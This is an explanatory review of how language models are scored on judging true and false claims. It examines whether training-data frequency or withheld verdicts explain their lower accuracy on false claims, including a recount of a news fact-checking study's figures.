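# Whether language models judge false claims less accurately than true ones, and whether training-data frequency explains the gap

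## How a model's judgement of a claim is tested and scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people sometimes use them to check whether something they have read is true. Researchers test how well a model does this by giving it a list of claims and counting how often it judges them correctly. A claim here is a checkable statement that is either true or false. An atomic claim states a single fact, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru".

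In several of these tests, models recognised true claims more reliably than they rejected false ones. The true-false gap is a model's accuracy on the true claims minus its accuracy on the false claims, in percentage points. A model that is right about 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones has a gap of 30 points, and a model that does better on false claims has a negative gap. One possible explanation is that true claims appear more often in the text that models learn from, but a gap of the same size can have other causes, some of which have more to do with the test than with the model.

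### How facts get into a model

A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it processes a huge collection of text and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its predictions) to predict each next word slightly better. Training on a sentence about Lima, for example, makes "Peru" a little more probable after "Lima is the capital of", and later training on unrelated text reverses some of that gain. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes this pattern of small gains at each exposure and forgetting in between. On this account, models do badly on facts that few texts mention, presumably because the gain fades before the next exposure.

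Models also recalled a fact markedly better when the training text had expressed it in several different ways, in experiments reviewed by *Facts in Stats* (2025). For *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of them. The references were better when the model was larger and when there was more scholarly work on the topic. Across 16 of the models, these two factors explained 60% of the variation in the references' quality.

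Much of what is on the web never reaches a model's training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) looked for the pages that would have answered questions on which search made a difference to the model. More than 60% of those pages were missing from the final training text, either because the developers had not selected the source or because a later filter had removed the page.

Most of this evidence concerns recall, where the model has to produce the fact. Judging a claim is easier. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could distinguish the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. Findings about recall are therefore only a rough guide to how models judge claims.

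### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends. That text contains no reports of later events, so unless someone supplies the information, the model can only judge claims about them by their plausibility or decline to judge.

A model's published cutoff date is only an approximate limit on what it knows. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes two dates for each model: a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the date its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 for both. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the data runs to July 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source, such as Wikipedia, can stop well before the advertised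 date, partly because new copies of the web contain many old pages. To be certain that a model has not read about an event, a tester has to choose one that happened after the model's release date, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats as the only strict limit.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' training cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events and looking for dates at which their scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. It declined 29% of questions about events before the first drop, 47% between the two, and 95% after the second. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, declined 99% of questions about events after its measured cutoff. A test of recent claims can therefore end up measuring whether a model is willing to guess.

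A claim's date is a poor guide to whether the model's training data covered the subject. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier on 61,514 claims from fact-checking organisations. GPT-4o did better on claims from after its training cutoff (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). The researchers point out that a new claim may concern an old event, and that a model's judgement may be affected by how a claim is worded.

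### With and without retrieval

In the simplest test, the model receives only the claim and an instruction. Saju and colleagues asked for "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if the model could not decide. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) uses this claim-only test as a baseline for what a model has stored, then adds evidence to the prompt to see how much it helps. Giving the model search results or documents along with the claim is called retrieval.

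Retrieval can greatly raise or lower a model's accuracy. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 three times with the same prompt on 63 real-world claims from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023). Accuracy was 81% with the claim alone, 87% with evidence gathered by human annotators, and 38% with passages from a simple keyword search. The sample is small, but a 43-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. In *CommunityFact* (2026), which used claims that arose after the models' training, every model without web access scored below the weakest model that had it. The two results are reasonably consistent, because the AVeriTeC claims date from 2021 or before, and a 2026 model has probably already read about many of them, perhaps in the fact-checks themselves.

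The claim-only test is more informative about the role of training-data frequency, because retrieval gives the model text that may never have appeared in its training data.

### Where the correct labels come from

Before a model can be scored, someone has to decide which claims are true. The cleanest method uses an answer key. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) took easy quiz questions and wrote true statements from the right options and false statements from the wrong ones. Another method uses a reference work. The annotators of *FEVER* (2018) marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia, with a third label for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. Some researchers check the claims themselves with web searches, as Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) did in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*.

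Many tests use claims that professional fact-checkers have already ruled on. These claims are realistic, but some rulings fall between true and false, and researchers have to reduce every ruling to one or the other. Saju and colleagues counted "half-true" and "misleading" claims as false, so they marked a model wrong if it called a half-true claim true.

Claims for which nobody can find any evidence are a worse problem. According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as refuted when they find no support for it, even if they find no evidence against it either. The AVeriTeC annotators had instructions to label such claims "not enough evidence", unless one would expect to find evidence and its absence was therefore informative. One example in their guidelines is the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence.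 An annotator who finds no earlier curfew leaves the claim undecided, because an earlier one might have left no trace online. The annotator may call "Shakira is Canadian" false, however, because people have written so much about the singer that a Canadian nationality would have shown up somewhere.

Direct counter-evidence is often unavailable. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) notes that fact-checkers also refute a claim by showing that its source does not support it, though the claim could still be true for some other reason.

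This weakness matters for the true-false gap because it affects almost only claims labelled false. Testers label some claims false because they found no evidence for them, but they rarely call a claim true because they found nothing. "I cannot verify this" may well be the best reply a model can give to such a claim, yet the test counts it as a failure on a false claim.

### Three outcomes and how to count them

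A model can reply to a claim with a right verdict, a wrong verdict, or no verdict, which is called "no assessment" or a withheld answer. Question-answering tests sort replies in much the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* grades answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and a wrong answer counts as incorrect no matter how much the model hedges.

Let N be the number of claims, R the number of right verdicts and W the number of wrong ones. The remaining N − R − W claims got no assessment. Three measures follow:

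- accuracy over all claims = R / N
- answer rate = (R + W) / N
- accuracy among answered claims = R / (R + W)

Accuracy over all claims, R / N, equals the answer rate, (R + W) / N, multiplied by the accuracy among answered claims, R / (R + W). It can therefore fall because the model judges claims less accurately or because it judges fewer of them. Terms vary between papers. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) calls accuracy among answered claims "reliable accuracy" and advises reading it together with how often the model abstains.

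It is not always clear whether a published accuracy figure covers all claims or only those the model answered. Saju and colleagues report that GPT-4o reached 73% accuracy, the highest of their five models, and gave no verdict on 43% of claims. These shares add up to 116%, so the 73% must be accuracy among answered claims, which puts GPT-4o's accuracy over all claims at about 42%. The small model LLaMA 3.1 8B had 64% accuracy and gave no verdict on only 10% of claims. If its accuracy was also measured among answered claims, it was right on about 57% of all claims, more than GPT-4o.

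*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 300 claims and evidence. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger model gave no verdict far more often, and was no more accurate when it gave one.

An invented example shows what this does to the true-false gap. Two models each judge 100 true and 100 false claims.

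| Model and claims | Right | Wrong | No assessment | Accuracy over all claims | Answer rate | Accuracy among answered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, true claims | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Model A, false claims | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Model B, true claims | 90 | 6 | 4 | 90% | 96% | 93.75% |
| Model B, false claims | 60 | 4 | 36 | 60% | 64% | 93.75% |

Both models have a gap of 30 points. Model A calls 40 false claims true. Model B does so only four times, and its verdicts are exactly as reliable on false claims as on true ones. Its whole gap comes from claims it did not judge. It might not have judged the 36 false claims it skipped equally well, since they may have been the hard ones. Anyone relying on these models to catch falsehoods would much prefer Model B, but accuracy over all claims does not distinguish the two.

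The answer rate also depends partly on the tester's prompt. When the research group Epoch AI ran *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 factual questions, with no added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI then added a short instruction saying that an uncertain guess was more useful than "I don't know", and the average rate of declining across the models it re-ran fell from 15% to under 1%. A prompt can also make models decline more often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true/false questions, and models began to withhold answers that they were able to give.

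### When false claims outnumber true ones

Fact-checkers mostly check claims that look wrong, so tests built from their work contain mostly false claims. In the AVeriTeC test set, 62% of the claims are refuted and 25.5% are supported. The larger of the two sets in the news study by Yao and colleagues has 165 true claims and 532 false ones.

If p is the share of true claims in a test, then

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy on true claims) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on false claims).

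A model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of true and false claims in the test. A model that judges 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones correctly scores 75% overall when there are equal numbers of each. The same model scores 67% on a test with 165 true and 532 false claims, and 83% if those numbers are swapped. Overall accuracy also doesn't show the gap between true and false claims, since a model that was right on 67% of both kinds would also score 67% on the first of these two tests. A program that answered "false" to every claim in that test would score 76%, higher than either model.

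Davidson and colleagues correct for unequal numbers of true and false claims by subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer. If nine candidates in ten are correct, a model has to be right more than 90% of the time to score above zero. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of unequal numbers, but it cannot show a gap, because a model that scores 90% on true claims and 60% on false ones gets the same average as a model that scores 75% on both. A study of the gap therefore has to report the two accuracies separately. Even then, they depend on both how well a model tells true claims from false ones (its discrimination) and any general tendency to say "true" or "false" (its answering tendency).

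### Claim frequency and documentation

Training data can contain more about one claim than another in two senses. Claim frequency is the number of times the text states the claim, and documentation is the amount of text about the claim's subject, whatever that text says.

"Shakira is Canadian" has a claim frequency of roughly zero, but its subject is heavily documented. A model can reject the claim without having seen it in training, because many pages give her birthplace as Colombia. A false claim about who opened a village library in 1987 also has a frequency of zero, but the model has almost no information with which to reject it. A popular myth differs from both because it is a false claim that appears often.

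If a model's accuracy depends on claim frequency, it should judge false claims less accurately because few people state them, whether the subject is Shakira or the library. If accuracy depends on documentation, the model should have little trouble with false claims about famous subjects. A gap between true and false claims would then appear mainly in tests where the false claims concern obscure subjects more often than the true ones do. The subjects' obscurity would be a confound, meaning a difference between the two groups of claims, other than truth, that could produce the gap. A matched pair, meaning a true claim and a false one that differ only in the detail that makes the second false, keeps documentation nearly equal while claim frequency differs.

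Either quantity is hard to measure. *LMEnt* (2025) counts the passages in which a fact's subject and its answer occur together, which is closer to claim frequency than the cruder measures in earlier work, such as the number of documents. But a page about Shakira's concerts in Toronto could add to the count for "Shakira" and "Canada" without mentioning her nationality. Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works per topic, and they acknowledge that this count rises both when authors repeat one fact and when they add new ones. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) raises the further difficulty that a model may be able to work out a fact, or make a good guess at it, from text that never states it. Davidson and colleagues consider a model's exposure to any one real fact nearly impossible to estimate, even with the full training text, so they taught their models invented facts.

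## The view that true claims are judged better because they are written about more

According to the frequency view, language models judge true claims more accurately than false ones because true claims appear more often in their training text. For example, far more pages call Lima the capital of Peru than the capital of Chile.

In their study of machine-written news, Yao and colleagues hypothesized that models would misjudge false claims more often than true ones because true claims are "more likely to be represented in the training data than factually ...". As they expected, the models misjudged false claims more often.

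### Judging claims from invented news

The researchers had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GLM-4 (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI), write 92 news stories from prompts that each contained a mistake about the event, its time, its place or the people in it. One prompt asked for a report on Aryna Sabalenka winning the Australian Open women's final on January 20, 2024, a week before the match. Others described something impossible, such as Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers four years after his death, or just very unlikely, such as a volcano erupting in Massachusetts. The stories included local, national and international news.

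The researchers then extracted by hand every statement in the stories that could be checked. This gave them 1,337 atomic claims, 697 from GPT-4o's stories and 640 from GLM-4's. They left out vague remarks, such as that Sabalenka had played a great match, and rewrote each remaining statement to make sense on its own, replacing pronouns with names and adding dates and places. A single planted mistake could produce many false claims, because the model built the rest of the story on it. The volcano story, for instance, goes on to say that the eruption happened early in the morning near Worcester. Such additions are probably why false claims outnumber true ones by more than three to one.

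Both models judged all the claims, including those from their own stories. The researchers gave the date as August 1, 2024, and told the model to verify whether the claim was "accurate or false" and to reply as concisely as possible. They did not say it could decline to give a verdict, though the models often gave none. They ran the test once with randomness set to zero and once with it set higher, taking the majority of five replies in the second run. Their figures for true and false claims come from the first run.

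To label the claims, they searched the web themselves, using news databases, fact-checking sites and government records. They sorted the models' replies into five categories:

- a right verdict with no reason given
- a right verdict with correct reasoning
- a right verdict with faulty reasoning
- a wrong verdict
- no assessment

In one example of faulty reasoning, the model rejected a claim that quoted Naomi Osaka celebrating victory in the 2024 Australian Open final. Sabalenka won that final, but the model's reason was that the tournament takes place in January and it was now July.

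These are the results for GPT-4o on the claims from its own stories, with the first two categories combined:

| Claims | Right, reasoning correct or absent | Right, reasoning faulty | Wrong | No assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 143 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 165 |
| False | 201 | 5 | 29 | 297 | 532 |

GPT-4o judged 87% of the true claims correctly and 39% of the false ones, a gap of 48 points, although in most of its failures on false claims it withheld an answer. Accuracy was also higher on true claims, by 33 to 54 points, in the other three combinations of model and claims (GLM-4 on the same claims, and each model on the claims from GLM-4's stories).

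Across all four combinations, about 9% of the correct verdicts on false claims came with faulty reasoning, compared with fewer than 1% of those on true claims. This difference fits the frequency view reasonably well. A model with no relevant information about an invented event can still call it false, but only on some other ground, such as the time of year.

### One cause for three differences

Yao and colleagues found two more differences in the same data. The models did worse on local news than on national news, and worse on events than on lasting states, such as Sabalenka being Belarusian. The researchers attribute all three differences to models handling "well-documented, high-frequency information" better.

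This argument is appealing because one plausible cause would account for three results. More outlets cover the Olympics than a rave in Watertown, Massachusetts. A tennis player's nationality appears in every profile, but fewer articles mention the arena where a particular match took place. The researchers built the local-news comparison into the stories from the start because earlier work had suggested that models learn more about widely discussed events.

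However, Yao and colleagues did not count how often any training corpus stated the 1,337 claims, or how much of it concerned their subjects. For GPT-4o they could not have done so, since OpenAI has not released the training text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same problem, so instead of counting, it treats statements from well-known fiction as familiar to a model and newly invented ones as unfamiliar. Yao and colleagues have no such substitute. They assume that the true claims are more frequent because they are true, so the gap in accuracy cannot also be evidence that frequency caused it.

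This explanation also combines two different quantities, how well a subject is documented and how often a claim appears. The differences between national and local news, and between states and events, are mainly about documentation, while the difference between true and false claims is about claim frequency. Consider the true claim that the 2024 final took place at Rod Laver Arena and the false claim that it took place at Margaret Court Arena. Both concern the same heavily reported match, so documentation should help a model judge both. A model's poor performance on local news therefore does not show that it does badly on false claims because they are rare.

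The results for whole stories suggest that models judge a claim better when more has been written about the relevant facts. All the stories were false, and GPT-4o rejected 36 of the 47 it had written. According to Yao and colleagues, the models were very good at rejecting stories about famous people, such as Bryant, and much less certain about unlikely recent events. Presumably hardly anyone had written that Bryant was rejoining the Lakers, but a great many people had written about his death.

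### From repeated text to a stored association

If the view is right, repetition in the training text strengthens an association, which then leads the model to judge a claim confidently. There is good evidence for the first step.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in several training collections that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

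The researchers checked whether questions about rarely mentioned facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered one of their two sets of questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the rarest facts. The researchers also tested whether having more relevant documents causes a model to answer better. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. There was little difference on questions with few, because the first model had answered those badly too.

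One check by Kandpal and colleagues helps separate claim frequency from documentation. When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. More text about Dante is of little use for this question if it never mentions Florence. The count of joint mentions is a rough measure, though. When they read 300 of the documents counted, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

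Merullo, Smith and colleagues looked for the association inside the model in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it performs a complicated calculation. For some kinds of fact, a much simpler linear formula gives nearly the same result, and the same formula works for other musicians. The researchers took this as a sign that the model represents that kind of fact in an orderly way. In OLMo-7B, the formula worked consistently once the subjects and answers for a kind of fact had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the mentions came early or late in training.

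Here too, joint mentions were the best predictor. Their correlation with the formula's success was 0.82, against 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the answer. The thresholds are averages over a kind of fact, such as countries and their largest cities, so they do not mean a model must see each fact 1,000 times to learn it. Merullo and colleagues also found that the formula sometimes worked below the threshold.

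These were small or old models, and the leading models of late 2025 had stored far more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. It then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where a band played its first concert and which band played its first concert there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts.

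Rarity still mattered, mainly when the model had to retrieve a fact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. This gap of about 21 points fell to 12.5 when the model could reason before answering.

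Kandpal and colleagues also tested recall, which is harder than judging a claim, and they did not test whether models reject false statements. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reversed questions than on ordinary ones when they had to produce the answer, but that models did equally well on both when they could choose from a list. Rarity may likewise reduce accuracy less when models judge claims than when they recall answers. But even obscure Wikipedia topics are better documented than most local news, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other kinds of text.

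### From a stored association to a verdict

Models seem to have an internal signal for whether the subject of a question is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals for people and films, among other things. By changing them, they could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused. Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That model declines to answer by default, and recognising the subject suppresses the refusal.

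This helps to explain why models judge claims about heavily documented subjects confidently, but those judgments can still be wrong. The same post describes a model that, in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the recognition signal still had its usual effect in that case.

To judge a claim correctly, the model also has to distinguish true statements from false ones, and it may learn this later than it learns the facts themselves. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model memorised individual associations within a few training steps. It took much longer to develop an internal separation between true and false statements, which helped it predict the text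 that followed.

Together, these findings suggest how a model could reject the claim that Lima is the capital of Chile, much as it could reject "Shakira is Canadian". The model recognises Lima, and the city's strong association with Peru counts against the claim. The model has no such evidence when nobody had a reason to write the truth down, as with the fact that no volcano has erupted near Worcester.

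The frequency view is therefore strongest for false claims about obscure subjects or invented events, which make up much of the news study's material.

### Facts that appear only once

A mathematical argument also connects rare facts with errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that how often a model hallucinates, meaning that it produces a plausible but false statement, depends on how well it could sort valid statements from false ones.

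Imagine a list in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. Any language model gives each statement a probability, so one can use it to sort the list: a statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E| and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

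hallucination rate ≥ 2 × (share of the list sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those statements make up. A match between the two is a weak form of calibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If a false statement is above the cut-off, the model gives it a fairly high probability and so will sometimes write it. If valid statements are below the cut-off, a calibrated model still writes low-probability statements about as often as they appear in the training text. Most of these will be false, because false statements far outnumber valid ones.

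Birthdays are the standard example, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information might give every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364. It then classifies every date as an error and gets half the list wrong. By the formula, its hallucination rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is consistent with random guessing, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

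How often a model will be in this position depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a large share of the facts in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in countless documents, while an ordinary person's may appear in a single obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, the full result is that, with at least 99% probability,

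hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples about birthdays and s at 20%, the minimum is about 18%, less δ.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result that did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple counts from the training text should be enough to estimate how often a well-calibrated model will hallucinate.

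All this is good evidence that rare facts cause errors, but it does not explain why models would judge false claims less accurately than true ones. If the sorting test is treated as a test of verdicts, it even suggests the opposite for facts the model has not learned. A model that has not learned a person's birthday sorts every date as an error, so it is right about all 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, which would make the true-false gap negative. However, the cut-off is a mathematical device, and a chatbot that has to answer "true" or "false" may behave quite differently.

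The minimum rates also apply only to models straight after pretraining. Developers then train the models further, partly to make them admit uncertainty, and a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that models still often answer questions about these facts with fluent errors. GPT-4o mostly avoided such errors in the news study, where it withheld a verdict on 297 false claims and was wrong about 29.

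Repetition does not guarantee accuracy either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast country capitals with references to books and articles in a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Both tend to appear many times in training text, but models rarely get capitals wrong and have often invented references. The researchers suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store the details of references, in which case frequency is only part of the explanation even for recall.

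### What the view predicts

In the news study, true claims were presumably also written about more, so it is impossible to separate the effects of truth and frequency. The frequency view makes distinctive predictions about false claims that are written about often and true claims that are written about rarely.

If this view is right, models should judge true claims more accurately the more often the training text states them, and the gap between true and false claims should shrink when the true claims are rare. For example, if a village history is the only document that names the person who opened the library in 1987, a model should do little better on the true name than on a false one. If models judged such claims as accurately as claims about the capital of Peru, frequency would be unlikely to explain their success on true claims.

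Yao and colleagues argue that models judge false claims poorly because those claims are missing from the training text. If they are right, the gap should also shrink when the false claims are widely repeated. For example, many people have written about the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so a model should judge that claim better than a falsehood nobody has written about.

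This second prediction depends on what the text says about the myth. Much of the writing about the Great Wall says that the claim is false, which should help a model reject it. If most documents repeated a myth as fact, the same mechanism would strengthen the false association, making the model more likely to call the myth true and widening the gap. Kalai and colleagues also note that later training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models pick up in pretraining. A fair test would therefore count statements that assert the myth separately from statements that deny it, and preferably compare the same model before and after its later training.

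## The view that models withhold a verdict on false claims rather than misjudge them

In the news study, GPT-4o labeled only 29 of the false claims from its own stories as true, but it withheld a verdict on 297. On the withholding view, much of the accuracy gap between true and false claims consists of withheld verdicts like these, which the scoring counts as failures.

Yao and colleagues had predicted wrong verdicts, which they defined as calling a false claim true or a true claim false, so a withheld answer does not count as one.

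### The news study recounted

The gap can be recalculated from the published counts without the withheld answers. If right verdicts with faulty reasoning count as right, GPT-4o judged 206 of the 532 false claims from its own stories correctly (38.7%). It judged another 29 incorrectly and gave no verdict on the rest, so its accuracy on the claims it answered was 206/235 (87.7%). For true claims, its accuracy was 143/165 (86.7%) overall and 143/147 (97.3%) on those it answered. Excluding the withheld answers therefore reduces the gap from 48 points to 10.

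| Model and claims | Right | Wrong | No assessment | Accuracy over all claims | Accuracy among answered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on its own stories, true | 143 | 4 | 18 | 86.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o on its own stories, false | 206 | 29 | 297 | 38.7% | 87.7% |
| GLM-4 on GPT-4o's stories, true | 136 | 4 | 25 | 82.4% | 97.1% |
| GLM-4 on GPT-4o's stories, false | 149 | 8 | 375 | 28.0% | 94.9% |
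| GPT-4o on GLM-4's stories, true | 94 | 1 | 8 | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o on GLM-4's stories, false | 312 | 8 | 217 | 58.1% | 97.5% |
| GLM-4 on its own stories, true | 86 | 5 | 12 | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| GLM-4 on its own stories, false | 253 | 10 | 274 | 47.1% | 96.2% |

Over all claims, the models' accuracy is 33 to 54 points lower on false claims than on true ones. Counting only the claims a model answered, the gap on GPT-4o's stories is about 10 points for GPT-4o and 2 for GLM-4. On GLM-4's stories, it is 1 point for GPT-4o and −2 for GLM-4.

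The published table misprints GPT-4o's rate of wrong verdicts on the false claims from GLM-4's stories as 7.8%. The correct figure is 1.5% (8 of 537), and totals elsewhere in the paper confirm the count of eight. At 7.8%, GPT-4o would have been about eight times as likely to misjudge a false claim as a true one. With the correct figure, it misjudged a slightly larger share of false claims than of true ones on this set (1.5% against 1.0%) and a clearly larger share on its own stories (5.5% against 2.4%). GLM-4 misjudged a smaller share of false claims than of true ones on both sets, which is the opposite of the prediction.

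Three of the four gaps among answered claims are too small to be informative. GLM-4's negative gap, for example, rests on 5 wrong verdicts about true claims and 10 about false ones. The 10-point gap is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4o made 4 errors in 147 verdicts on true claims and 29 in 235 on false ones. That gap appeared only when GPT-4o judged its own stories, and Yao and colleagues noticed that both models made more errors on their own stories. Perhaps GPT-4o tends to accept the kind of statement it would write. But GLM-4 gave a verdict on only 157 of the same false claims, and it may have skipped the ones that GPT-4o got wrong.

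The recount favors the withholding view by counting right verdicts as correct even when the reasoning is faulty. Of the 84 such verdicts, 81 concerned false claims. If these count as wrong, the gap among answered claims is between 7 and 12 points in all four combinations. Scoring them as wrong is reasonable if the aim is to test whether the model had any relevant knowledge, and the result suggests that withholding does not explain quite all of the gap.

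It is also unclear how the models would have judged the claims they skipped, which may have been the hard ones. If GPT-4o had guessed at random instead of withholding answers, it would have correctly judged 92% of the true claims from its own stories and 67% of the false ones, a gap of 25 points.

When GPT-4o judged 47 false stories as wholes, it rejected 77% and withheld a verdict on only 2. This is only a hint, because a story contains many statements and one obvious mistake is enough to reject it. There were also no true stories for comparison.

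### How the scoring rule can reverse the gap

At least one benchmark accepts "undeterminable" as a right answer to a false claim. Under that rule, GPT-4o scores (206 + 297)/532, or 95%, on false claims from its own stories. Its score on the true claims stays at 87%, so the gap changes from 48 points to −8. In the other three combinations, the gap under this rule is between −7 and −16 points.

The scoring rule counts a withheld verdict as correct only when the claim is false. This is partly reasonable, because a person who learns that nobody can confirm a rumour has a reason not to believe it. But a model that declined to judge any claim would score 0% on true claims and 100% on false ones.

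Scorers also have to decide which replies count as withheld verdicts. The model answered the news claim that Kamala Harris was US president in 2024 by saying that she was vice president as of its last update and recommending a check of recent news. Yao and colleagues counted this as a correct verdict. When the claim was about a rave in Watertown, the model replied that it could not provide "real-time or future event information", which they counted as no assessment.

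These two cases are fairly easy to classify, but many hedged replies are not, and the result could depend on who reads them. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages that each called their conclusion "probable". ChatGPT wrote a firm headline when the conclusion was that humans are the main cause of climate change, and a weaker one when it was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. A model that classifies other models' replies might likewise read the same hedge as a verdict when the claim is true and as doubt when it is false.

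### What changed when GPT-4o had search results

If withholding verdicts produces the gap, the gap should shrink when the model answers more often. Yao and colleagues came close to testing this when they searched Google for each of the 697 claims from GPT-4o's stories and gave the model up to five text results with each claim.

| Claims and condition | Right | Wrong | No assessment | Accuracy over all claims | Accuracy among answered claims |
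|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, claim only | 143 | 4 | 18 | 86.7% | 97.3% |
| True, with search | 112 | 24 | 29 | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| False, claim only | 206 | 29 | 297 | 38.7% | 87.7% |
| False, with search | 381 | 68 | 83 | 71.6% | 84.9% |

With search results, the model withheld answers on 16% of all claims, down from 45% without them, and the accuracy gap between true and false claims went from 48 points to −4. This is weaker support for the withholding view than it looks, because 19 of the 52 points came from the model doing worse on true claims. It misjudged 24 true claims with search results and only 4 without.

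GPT-4o withheld 203 fewer answers than before, and it called 195 more claims false but only 8 more true. An accurate judge would also have shifted toward calling claims false, since most of them were, but it would not have started rejecting true claims.

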